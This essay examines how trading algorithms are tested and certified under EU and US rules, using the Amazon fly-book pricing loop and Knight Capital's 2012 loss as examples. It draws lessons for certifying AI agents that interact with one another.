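# What pre-deployment testing of trading algorithms shows about certifying interacting AI agents

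## How trading algorithms meet in a market, and what it means to test one alone

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures, currencies and other assets by computer program. A trading algorithm decides at least one feature of an order (whether to send it, when, at what price or for how much) with little or no human involvement. For about fifteen years, financial regulators have required firms to test these programs, limit them, label them and be able to stop them. This is the longest-running attempt to approve automated agents that act on one another, which makes it an obvious precedent for approving AI agents that will deal with other AI agents. A recurring problem is that a firm can test its own program carefully and still know little about what happens once other firms' programs respond to it.

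### From a fund's instruction to a trade

*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes how an order usually gets from a fund manager to a trading algorithm. A manager who wants 600 shares of a company enters the order in the fund's order management system, which checks it against the fund's rules and the law and may merge it with colleagues' orders for the same share. A trader on the fund's dealing desk then forwards it to a broker and picks one of the broker's execution algorithms to carry it out. The execution algorithm is meant to buy the 600 shares cheaply, but it does not choose what to buy. The order it starts from is called the parent order.

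Sending a large order all at once can move the price against the trader. An exchange or similar trading venue keeps an order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders ranked by price. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which sellers offer 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and 200 at $586.10, with the next offer at $586.89. A single order for 600 shares would use up the first three offers and raise the lowest available price by 95 cents. It would also reveal that a large buyer had arrived.

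So the algorithm cuts the parent order into child orders and releases them over time. Beason and Wahal had data on four widely used algorithms and 961 institutions from 2012 to 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 of stock and ran for 84 minutes. The 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or roughly 130 per parent order. Hardly any of these were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Most were limit orders, which set the highest price the buyer will pay and can wait in the book until someone accepts that price.

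Before a child order leaves the firm, it goes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can stop it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known to practitioners as RTS 6, requires a price collar that blocks orders outside a set price range, along with limits on the value and size of an order and on the number of messages. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found that many run these checks on an internal server, so an order that breaches a limit does not get past the firm's own gateway.

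The venue's matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, matches the order with the best price first. When prices are equal, it usually matches the earlier order first. A child order with no match stays in the order book.

Then other people's programs respond. Market makers quote a price to buy and a price to sell and earn the gap between them, and their software moves both quotes when buying picks up. Fast traders look for traces of a parent order, which is why execution algorithms add some noise to the pattern of their child orders. Other funds' algorithms, working on their own parent orders in the same share, adjust to the changed book. Beason and Wahal found that ten seconds after an aggressively priced child order, quotes had moved by 2.03 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 12 cents on a $586 share. After a passive order, one that only joined the queue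 or stood behind it, they had still moved by 0.84 basis points. Some of that could be timing, if algorithms tend to send orders when the price is about to move anyway. But an order that hasn't traded can hardly move a price unless someone reacts to it, and that reaction changes the book for the next child order.

### Four kinds of test

Firms check a trading algorithm in four main ways, which differ in what reacts to the algorithm's orders.

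A conformance test checks that the algorithm exchanges messages correctly with a venue's software. The Australian exchange, ASX (2026), publishes the script for its test. The customer's program logs on, enters a limit order and must get back a report with the status "new". It changes the price or quantity and must get back "replaced", then cancels an order and must get back "cancelled". On a call, exchange staff also test how the program handles problems such as an expired password or a switch to backup systems. *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, the chapter of European law that obliges venues to require these tests, adds the loss of a data feed and the resumption of trading within the day. Only the venue's software responds to the algorithm during the test, not other traders, and a program that consistently made losing trades could pass.

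A backtest runs the algorithm on recorded market data. In the crudest version, the tester assumes that every order trades at the last recorded price. A better version feeds the recorded orders in sequence through a working matching engine, so that the algorithm's purchases use up shares that were on offer. The order book then changes in response to the algorithm, but the recorded traders' behaviour does not. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own set-up, where no recorded participant reprices, withdraws or changes behaviour in response to the agents under test. According to *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), a simulator that ignores the effect of the user's own trades on the market overstates profits and understates risk.

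In a simulated market, artificial traders respond to the algorithm's orders. Balch and colleagues, several of them at the bank J.P. Morgan, tested a large order in both a replay of recorded trading and a simulated market. In the replay, which used an hour of real order messages, a test agent bought or sold twice the quantity waiting at the best price, 100 times in each direction. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path (all the way for sales, most of the way for purchases). The simulated market had 100 simple artificial traders, each with a private valuation of the share and a running estimate of its true worth. The researchers ran every session twice on the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, so any difference had to come from the order. In this market, the price settled at a new level. The order had left the artificial traders holding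 different quantities of the share, valuing the next one differently and seeing different quotes.

The two set-ups used different order sizes and clocks, so the shapes of the two price paths can be compared, but not their magnitudes. Balch and colleagues could not say for certain which path was more realistic, since nobody can rerun a real trading day with one order removed. They thought the lasting shift fitted existing models better.

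The weak point of a simulated market is its simulated traders. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (2026) warns that a simulator can produce a realistic-looking stream of orders and still misrepresent how the market responds to a new order, so an agent trained in it would learn the wrong costs for its trades. Some tests that firms call simulations are replays of past data. Of the firms the FCA reviewed, some used "simulation testing" to mean invented scenarios, some used it to mean recorded periods of market stress, and the rest used it for a mixture of the two.

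The remaining option is a small live trial, in which the firm runs the algorithm under tight limits in the production environment, the live systems that send real orders. RTS 6 requires firms to set those limits beforehand, including the number of instruments and the value and number of orders, and the FCA saw firms send small pilot trades and closely examine the results. Other traders react to the algorithm's orders in a live trial, but those orders are small. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) notes that researchers commonly assume a small order has negligible lasting effect on the price. To the extent that this is true, the trial leaves out the lasting price effect that matters at full size. It also samples only the traders who happen to be active at the time.

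An isolated test runs one algorithm or agent against inputs that do not react to it, as a backtest does. A conformance test also counts as isolated here, because the venue's software only acknowledges and matches orders and has no strategy of its own. In an interaction test, the algorithm or agent being tested and the others in the test react to each other. Simulated markets, which use invented counterparties, and live trials, which trade at a fraction of the real size, are both interaction tests.

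### Two booksellers

A simple case of two programs that work alone but fail together comes from outside finance. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. He reported that Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The second new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

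Eisen worked out the pattern by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules are reasonable. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so its price had to cover that purchase. Tying a price to a competitor's was ordinary practice, and *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the Financial Times on the third-party software that let any seller do it.

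If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is *b*, profnath moves to 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983*b*, or about 1.268*b*. Every round adds nearly 27 percent, so at one round a day the price doubles about every three days. This matches the published figures. Ten rounds from $2,198,177.95 gives $23.7 million, and January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that Eisen watched for ten days, from 8 to 18 April, and that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 at the end of that period. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the climb had started from about those prices, it would have taken 51 rounds to reach the peak, which means neither seller looked at the price for about seven weeks.

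Neither rule shows a problem when tested alone. Against a rival whose price is fixed at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 every day, and bordeebook's sets $127.06. Using a recorded history of rival prices instead changes little, because bordeebook's price can never exceed 1.270589 times the highest price in the recording.

If each seller sets its price by multiplying the other's, one by *m* and the other by *k*, the price after *n* rounds is the starting price times (*mk*)ⁿ. The price grows without limit if *mk* is above 1 and stays constant if *mk* is exactly 1. If *mk* is below 1, it shrinks towards zero unless somebody has set a floor. Profnath's rule would have made prices climb against any rival that marked up by more than about 0.2 percent. Bordeebook's would have done the same against any rival that undercut it by less than about 21 percent, which must be nearly every undercutter.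 But each seller's own test includes only its own multiplier, while a competitor sets the other and can change it at any time.

This is an interaction failure, which is harm that arises from how several systems respond to one another even though each does what its builders intended.

Isolated testing could have helped the booksellers somewhat. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. From an ordinary starting price, a ceiling of $500 would have stopped the climb within a week. A seller can test a ceiling with no rival present, by feeding the program an absurd price and checking whether its own price stays under the limit. The price collars in RTS 6 work on the same principle. A ceiling limits the damage from a loop but does not reveal the loop. To find it, bordeebook needed only to run its rule for a few rounds against one imaginary undercutter.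 That test was easy for anyone who thought of it, but it gets much harder when there are hundreds of rivals who keep their rules secret.

### What a certificate would claim

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, which often involve other agents. A certificate is a signed statement that a system has passed stated tests for a stated use. Finance already has a draft format for such certificates. The FIX Trading Community is the industry body that maintains the messaging language most trading systems share. Its *FIX Algorithm Testing & Certification Recommended Practices* (2026) recommends that a certificate document the tests, report the results against pass/fail targets, and define the algorithm precisely instead of only giving its identifier. Mondo Visione's *FIX Releases New Guidelines On Algo Testing And Certification* (2026) reports that the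 same working group is now turning to testing AI agents.

Bordeebook could have had such a certificate. It would have described the pricing rule exactly, listed a year of recorded prices as the test data, and reported that the output stayed in range. All of this would still have been true on the day the book was priced at $23.7 million. The problem is worse for AI agents that buy or negotiate, because they have no single multiplier that a tester could multiply by another agent's to predict how they will interact. Anyone who certifies how an agent behaves among others has to state which other agents were involved, how many there were, and how they were free to respond.

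Eisen does not report whether either bookseller tested anything. Trading firms and venues leave better records, so when they fail we can say more about what they had tested, what happened live, and whether an isolated test would have shown the problem or only an interaction test would have.

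## The European rules: testing, limited deployment and a certificate to the exchange

European law divides the testing of a trading algorithm between the firm that runs it and the venue where it trades. The firm's duties are in RTS 6, the regulation that requires the price collars and trial limits described above. The venue's duties are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 7. Both set detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. They took effect in January 2018, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU.

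Together, the European rules require a firm to do a lot of testing. But only one of the things it must test for concerns the algorithm's effect on the rest of the market, and the venue that receives the firm's certification on this point has no duty to check it.

### Before the first order

The firm starts with a written method for developing and testing its algorithms. Article 5 of RTS 6 requires a method that ensures four things about each algorithm:

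- it does not behave in an unintended way;
- it complies with the firm's own obligations under RTS 6;
- it complies with the rules and systems of the venues where it trades;
- it does not contribute to disorderly trading, it keeps working when markets are under stress, and the firm can switch it off if necessary.

A person designated by the firm's senior management then authorises the deployment and every substantial update. RTS 6 gives regulators no part in this approval. Algorithms that only choose investments are exempt from testing if people place the orders by hand.

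A firm can check most of the list by itself, but not whether its algorithm will contribute to disorder, because that can happen only when other traders respond to the algorithm.

Article 6 requires a firm to run a conformance test when it joins a venue, when the venue materially changes its systems, and before the firm deploys or materially updates an algorithm.

Article 7 requires the firm to run the other tests in an environment separate from production, the systems used for live trading. RTS 6 defines production broadly, to include market data, databases, risk controls and the systems that process completed trades. The firm can build its own test environment or use one from a venue, a vendor or the broker that gives it market access, but it remains responsible for the testing either way.

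Separating testing from live trading is sensible, since a test order that reaches the market is a real order. But it also makes interaction testing harder, because live competitors are absent from the test environment. Before deployment, firms can test an algorithm only against recorded, scripted or artificial traders. When the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, consulted on the regime, some firms asked for a looser rule that would, for example, let them trade dummy instruments on the live system. ESMA (2021) was not persuaded and pointed to the risks of experimenting with new strategies.

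The algorithm trades against real competitors at the next stage, the limited live deployment under Article 8. The firm must limit the strategy's orders, instruments and positions, and the number of venues it can reach. An explanatory note at the start of RTS 6 extends this caution to algorithms that have already run successfully on another venue, and calls for closer monitoring than usual. The regulation does not specify how long the limits last, or what the firm must observe before it raises them.

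### Yearly checks and a stress test

Once a year, the firm's risk managers must review its algorithms, controls and approval procedures and write a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies identified in the report.

The same yearly exercise includes a stress test, which sounds like the place to find out how an algorithm behaves in a turbulent market. Mostly it isn't. Under Article 10, the firm takes the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, doubles it, and checks that its systems can cope. It then does the same with its highest volume of trading. If the busiest day brought 10 million messages, the firm tests with 20 million. (RTS 6 does not specify whether to count by the day or by the second.)

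This test measures capacity, so an algorithm that reacts badly to its competitors can still pass if it runs at twice the usual speed without crashing. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance for national regulators and firms, likewise describes it as a test of the systems' capacity to process messages and trades.

Bordeebook's pricing program would also have passed a test at twice its peak volume. It changed the price of the fly book once a day, so the test would have required only two changes a day. The program could easily have made both, even while pricing the book at $23 million.

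The two compulsory tests in Article 10 both concern volume, though its opening words mention "market stresses" and a firm may design harder tests. The six-month window also makes the compulsory tests less demanding after a quiet half-year. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation thought the formula too rigid and wanted to choose realistic scenarios instead, citing the sudden volatility of early 2020.

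Article 11 covers changes made between the yearly reviews. A designated person must review any material change to the production environment before it is made, in proportion to its size. The firm must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change in how its systems work. It must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

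### Checks on live orders

Because testing will miss some faults, Article 15 of RTS 6 requires the pre-trade controls to sit between the algorithm and the venue. In addition to the price collars and the caps on orders and messages, firms need an execution throttle, which disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm can still send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

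A mistaken sale in May 2022 prompted ESMA and the national regulators to examine pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA's briefing therefore distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which are warnings they can dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks. A limit does not count as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, or if a trader can avoid it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

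In the briefing, ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to its child orders, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent order. Suppose an algorithm has a parent order to buy 600 shares and splits it into child orders of five shares each, but fails to register its own purchases and so keeps sending more. Each child order would be well within a limit of, say, 1,000 shares, so a firm that checked only child orders would not notice when the total passed 600.

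Controls like these can stop some interaction failures that nobody foresaw, as a price ceiling would have stopped the booksellers. But each firm sets them for its own orders, so ten firms can all stay within their limits while their algorithms sell into the same falling market.

Article 16 requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading. Both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to the trader must do this. They monitor the firm's own orders, while RTS 7 requires the venue to monitor all its members' orders, individually and in aggregate, with alerts within five seconds. The venue can therefore notice when several firms' algorithms rush into the same trade, but only on its own market and only after they have started.

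### The certificate to the exchange

Article 9 of RTS 7, one of two articles that involve the venue in testing, requires the venue to provide a conformance test and make its members use it. The venue sends the results only to the member tested, so other traders don't see how that member's software performed.

Article 10 covers how algorithms behave. Before a member deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, the venue must require the member to certify that it has tested the algorithm "to avoid contributing to or creating disorderly trading conditions", and to explain the means it used. The venue must offer an environment for this testing. This can be either a simulator that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or a set of test symbols, which are dummy instruments for members to trade.

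A good simulator might show how other traders respond to an algorithm, whereas a test symbol shows this only if someone else is trading it at the time with a realistic strategy. Yet a recital of RTS 7 treats a venue that provides test symbols as having fully met its duty.

The recitals weaken the testing requirements in other ways too. One says the test is meant to examine how the algorithm reacts to conditions that may create a disorderly market. A replay of a bad trading day would test that, but not how the market reacts to the algorithm, which is the other half of the problem. Under another recital, a member's declaration is a "sufficient guarantee", and the venue doesn't have to validate the means of testing or the outcome. The same recital lets members use their own test environment instead of the venue's.

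European law therefore requires the firm to certify that it has tested for disorder and to describe how it did so. Article 10 does not require the firm to report the result.

### Euronext's procedure

Euronext runs exchanges in seven cities, including Paris, Amsterdam and Milan. Its August 2025 policy (Euronext, 2025) shows how an exchange applies these articles, and how much more effort goes into checking conformance than into checking behaviour.

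For a conformance test, the customer first works through a script alone on Euronext's test platform, then books a session with an analyst for the parts that need coordination. Euronext's staff can inject orders, generate trades, halt an instrument or move its price limits, so the program is tested on events it cannot produce itself. The analyst checks that the messages came in the right order, the connection held and no errors occurred. A customer that passes gets a certificate with the results, and one that fails has to fix the software and retake the part it failed.

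How much of this a customer must do depends on what is new:

| What Euronext requires | Typical cases |
|---|---|
| Full test | A new software vendor; a member with new in-house software or a new message protocol |
| Partial test, limited to certain functions | A member adding functions to its software; a member or vendor upgrading its software |
| Self-certification by web form | A new member using a vendor's certified software; a member taking its software to another Euronext market or instrument |

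The web form is a reasonable shortcut for conformance. Software that exchanges messages correctly with Euronext in Paris will very probably do so in Lisbon. But the other traders in Lisbon are different, and the algorithm may affect prices differently there. RTS 6 requires firms to adapt their tests to each market where they deploy an algorithm, but firms are responsible for this themselves, and the form does not cover it.

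The last two pages of Euronext's policy cover algorithms' behaviour. They quote Article 10 and make each member solely responsible for adequate testing. A member can use the test platform to try an algorithm under stressed conditions. If Euronext asks, the member should be able to provide its test evidence and describe its methods and the nature of the algorithm's logic.

Every member must submit an algorithm declaration, which identifies the algorithms it uses. Each order carries a short code for the algorithm that made the decision and another for the algorithm that executed it. The member uses an online tool to link each short code to a longer identifier, which Euronext needs for its reports to regulators. The deadline is 22:30 on the day the algorithm first sends orders, so an algorithm can trade for a whole session before Euronext knows its full identity. Under this procedure, Euronext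 learns which algorithm is trading but has to ask how the firm tested it, although it may collect the Article 10 statement through other membership paperwork.

### Are venues ticking boxes?

In *Algo Certification in Electronic Financial Markets under MiFID II*, an interview in the trade publication A-Team Insight, Nick Idelson said that many venues had relied on checkboxes on their websites and that this did not meet the legal requirement. He also argued that backtests are not enough and that firms need a test environment in which the algorithms respond to each other.

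Idelson has a commercial interest here. FIX Trading Community's page *Nick Idelson* gives his job as technical director of TraderServe, whose main product, AlgoGuard, tests whether algorithms are stable. He also co-chairs the FIX working group that wrote a standard for algorithm certificates. Both the company and the working group would gain if venues demanded better evidence.

Other evidence supports much of the claim. Respondents to ESMA's consultation said that venues asked members to certify their own stress tests. Venues argued that their role was to provide test environments and obtain confirmation that members had tested. Some firms seemed unaware that they had to explain their tests, apparently because that duty appears only in the rules for venues. They would probably have known about it if every venue had been asking for an explanation.

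Idelson is only partly right about the law. Ticking a box is not enough, because the member must also state the means of testing. A tick and a sentence would probably be enough, since the venue need not judge whether those means were any good. Neither Idelson nor ESMA counts the venues that accept just a tick, so the claim that "many" do is still an impression.

Practitioners had a similar impression of conformance tests. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a peer-reviewed study, draws on interviews in 2021 with 19 people who worked for or with British firms, three of them regulators. One interviewee said that relying on the venue's conformance test "would just tick boxes", and that his own firm's tests went much further. Another recalled that his firm had hired consultants a month before the rules took effect and told them to do the minimum. A third, who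 had long overseen algorithms, admitted being unable to read code.

The same interviewees could not recall any incident caused by a failure in pre-deployment controls. This is some evidence that the controls work, but the interviewer recruited them through his professional network, and people may not volunteer their firm's worst incidents. The interviews also took place before the mistaken sale of May 2022.

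### What firms test in practice

The FCA's review of ten trading firms is more recent. FCA staff read each firm's self-assessment and validation report, requested further data and met the firms. The review is therefore good evidence about the firms' procedures, but weaker evidence about how their algorithms behave.

Conformance testing was mostly satisfactory, and some firms ran many more tests than the venue required. Firms deployed algorithms cautiously and gradually. Many reviewed an old algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they took it to another market, which partly fills the gap left by Euronext's web form. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls.

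Simulation testing was more uneven. Some firms put a lot of money and expertise into it and quickly added new episodes of market stress to their test data. The FCA found that testing at other firms was unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market scenarios. Firms that bought their algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' tests, even though the firms remain fully responsible for the algorithms in law. Some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the product. Several respondents to ESMA had already complained that vendors use intellectual property rights to withhold the code and data firms need for proper testing.

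Some respondents to that consultation also complained that venues' test environments were suitable only for checking conformance and connectivity, testing simple algorithms and doing some stress testing. Many wanted more realism, including real instruments instead of mock ones and a guarantee that there would be orders to trade against. The last request suggests that a venue's test market could have few or no other participants. Firms also reported that they sometimes had to build a special version of their software just to take a certification test. Respondents pointed out that this defeats the purpose of the test, because firms then trade with a different version.

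Venues and firms disagreed about who should fix this. Venues told ESMA that only the firm can vouch for its algorithm. Firms replied that realistic testing depends on the venues, which know best what trading on their markets is like. Both have a point, because a venue sees everyone's orders but not the code behind them, and a firm can see only its own code. Many algorithms also trade on several venues at once, which no single venue can simulate.

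### The interaction test that ESMA proposed

As a remedy, ESMA's consultation proposed guidance that would focus behavioural tests on the interaction between the algorithm and the market. The tests were to detect in particular whether the algorithm amplified price movements that had no real economic cause. The booksellers' programs amplified each other's price movements in much this way. ESMA intended to write the scenarios or other elements of such a test into RTS 6.

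It also proposed defining disorderly trading conditions as those that compromise the fair, orderly and transparent execution of trades. Firms have been certifying that they tested against disorderly trading conditions, a phrase that RTS 6 and RTS 7 use without defining.

ESMA dropped the proposed definition after most respondents said that it added nothing or that no single definition could fit every kind of market. A slight majority considered their existing tests good enough, and ESMA replaced the proposed guidance with a plan to amend RTS 6 at some later review. The amended rules would require tests to ensure certain outcomes, such as no contribution to excess volatility, and firms would choose how to show that their tests did so.

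An outcome of that kind would at least make firms' results comparable. Showing that outcome would still require an interaction test run once with the algorithm and once without it, as Balch and colleagues did for a large order. ESMA's February 2026 briefing is still based on the original articles on testing. ESMA's July 2024 proposal to recast RTS 7 focused on circuit breakers, which halt or constrain trading after sharp price moves, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025).

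There was a reasonable case for leaving the rules alone. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021) summarises ESMA's overall conclusion that the regime had met its objectives and that no fundamental issues had emerged. Respondents relied heavily on the example of the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when markets were extremely volatile and algorithmic trading firms caused no major trouble.

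It is hard to credit the testing rules with that, however. According to ESMA's figures, price moves triggered circuit breakers around 2,400 times in the second week of March 2020 and 4,000 times in the third, against a long-term average of about 150 a week. These interruptions to trading may have contributed as much to the calm as any testing firms had done beforehand.

### When a changed algorithm needs a new test

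A test result applies to the algorithm as it was when tested. ESMA's 2026 briefing addresses what counts as one algorithm and when it has changed enough to need retesting.

A program that determines at least one feature of an order counts as an algorithm, even if a trader has to approve the order before it is sent. A strategy is a set of decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective and produces observable trading behaviour. Firms had been using their own definitions. Some treated all their trading across many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others claimed to have thousands. Both practices make it hard for a regulator to judge whether a firm has tested everything, or to trace market disorder to the strategy responsible.

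A material change to an algorithm triggers a new test. A change is material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. The examples include new decision rules, a different way of splitting orders, altered risk limits, a replacement data feed, a move to new instruments or venues, and retraining a machine-learning component.

ESMA warns that minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a firm recalibrates an algorithm every week and its typical order grows by 1 percent each time, its orders will be 68 percent larger after a year. The firm will miss this if it compares each version with the previous one instead of the last one it tested. The FCA found that some firms do look for changes that staff wrongly classed as immaterial, but that others had not clearly documented what a material change is.

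ESMA's examples all involve changes to the firm's own software, its suppliers, its access to the market or the range of things it trades, and none involves a change in the competition. If half the other market makers in a share replace their algorithms, the firm's certificate remains valid because its own program has not changed, although the test may no longer describe how that program behaves. Bordeebook's rule was harmless until another seller undercut it by too little. ESMA does expect firms to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions that could make those controls ineffective, but it does not extend this to the algorithms.

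Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. ESMA instead applies the existing articles to AI. Firms should cover AI in their yearly self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. They should also allow for it when setting pre-trade controls, because some firms now use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals. A conventional algorithm then turns those signals into orders, often with no human involved.

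A model that retrains every night would seem to need a new test every morning if retraining counts as a material change. But if each night's adjustment is too small to count, the model can drift a long way without being retested. ESMA tells firms to manage the risk of drift but sets no threshold, so each firm has to decide how much drift is acceptable.

### A common format for certificates

The law leaves the form of the certificate open, and the FIX Trading Community has tried to standardise it. Its *EP292 added to FIX Latest (Algo Certification)* announced nine new types of electronic message. Four request, deliver and acknowledge certificates, and the other five define, start and report on suites of tests. Each suite contains an algorithm with its settings and several scenarios, which are made up of steps that can run in sequence or overlap. The results can cover several measures.

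The format does not favour any kind of test, so a certificate could report either a session in which dozens of algorithms reacted to one another or a backtest. FIX also does not specify how to combine the results into a verdict. The standard does not determine whether an algorithm passes a scenario if it does well on three measures and badly on a fourth, or whether it passes a suite of twenty scenarios if it fails one. A venue therefore could not assume that two certificates marked "pass" meant the same thing.

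FIX Trading Community's *EP292* page describes the certificate as a way to give the venue the test results, whereas Article 10 requires only the means of testing. FIX's Recommended Practices, released in June 2026, explain how to set up the systems for a test, run it, approve the algorithm and send the certificate. At the release, FIX's executive director, Jim Kaye, acknowledged "a lack of consistency" in how firms had met and communicated the requirement until then, Mondo Visione reported. The practices allow for a certificate that meets the legal minimum and a much fuller record that the firm can keep in its own inventory. A firm with an unflattering test result can therefore follow the practices and still send its exchange very little information.

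The messages can also include the version of each software module in the trading system and in the test system. A venue could use this information to check whether the program sending orders is the one the firm tested, but RTS 7 does not require it to.

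## The US market access rule and Knight Capital, 2012

American law focuses on the last point at which a broker can stop an order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule makes a broker responsible for every order that reaches an exchange through its connection, whether a person or a program generated it. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) does not contain the words "algorithm" or "test".

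On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. In March of that year, its chief executive had signed the certificate that the rule requires.

### What a broker has to do

The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a privately run venue that also matches orders. A fund that trades through one of these brokers has to pass the broker's checks.

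For the main financial check, the broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would take the running total past the threshold. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period. Other controls enforce the law, for instance by blocking orders in securities that a customer may not trade.

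SEC staff clarified the rule in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A broker can't let an offending order through and then try to cancel it, because the order might trade first. A broker connected to several exchanges must keep the sum of a customer's limits on them within the customer's total limit. It can split a $5 million limit into $2 million on one exchange and $3 million on another, but it can't allow the full $5 million on both. The rule doesn't cover futures, so when a firm buys shares and sells futures against them, these checks apply only to the share purchase.

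Brokers use business judgement to set each threshold, but the staff expect them to be able to explain their choice. The staff also let a broker raise a threshold after an order has hit it, if the broker follows its own procedures and records the reason. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, even when an exchange or a vendor supplies the software.

At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps this certificate in its own records, whereas a European firm certifies to the exchange that it has tested an algorithm.

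Europe requires similar checks on orders before they reach the market, and also requires tests of each algorithm before it trades. The advantage of the American approach is that nobody has to foresee the cause of a failure. A capital threshold stops a runaway program whether the trouble began with a typing error, a bug or a loop between two firms' algorithms. The SEC adopted the rule partly to protect other traders and the stability of the financial system, but each threshold, like Europe's pre-trade controls, covers only one broker's or one customer's orders.

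### How Knight prepared for 1 August

Knight's trading, for itself and its customers, accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August.

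The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003 but had left the code on its servers, where the router could still run it. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg had no working way to stop, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

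The new code for the exchange's scheme was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A server with the new code would send an order marked "yes" to the new function, but a server that still had only the old code would start Power Peg.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days, but a technician failed to copy it to the eighth. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

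### Forty-five minutes

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS began processing orders eligible for pre-market trading. An internal system sent e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

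After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

Senior staff noticed almost immediately that large positions were building up. The trades went into an account that Knight used partly for trades its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. The screen staff used to monitor the firm's positions did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones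 came from.

The technology team searched for the cause while SMARS remained connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural response to a failure on the day of an upgrade. But that code was the only thing keeping those servers from running Power Peg. Without it, the flag activated the old function there too, and more parent orders turned into continuous streams of child orders.

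Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the opening. By then, Power Peg had processed 212 parent orders, which produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

On average, each parent order led to nearly 19,000 executions of about 100 shares each. A cap on the size of a single order might well have blocked nothing. The fault showed up only in the running total, which ESMA now expects European firms to check.

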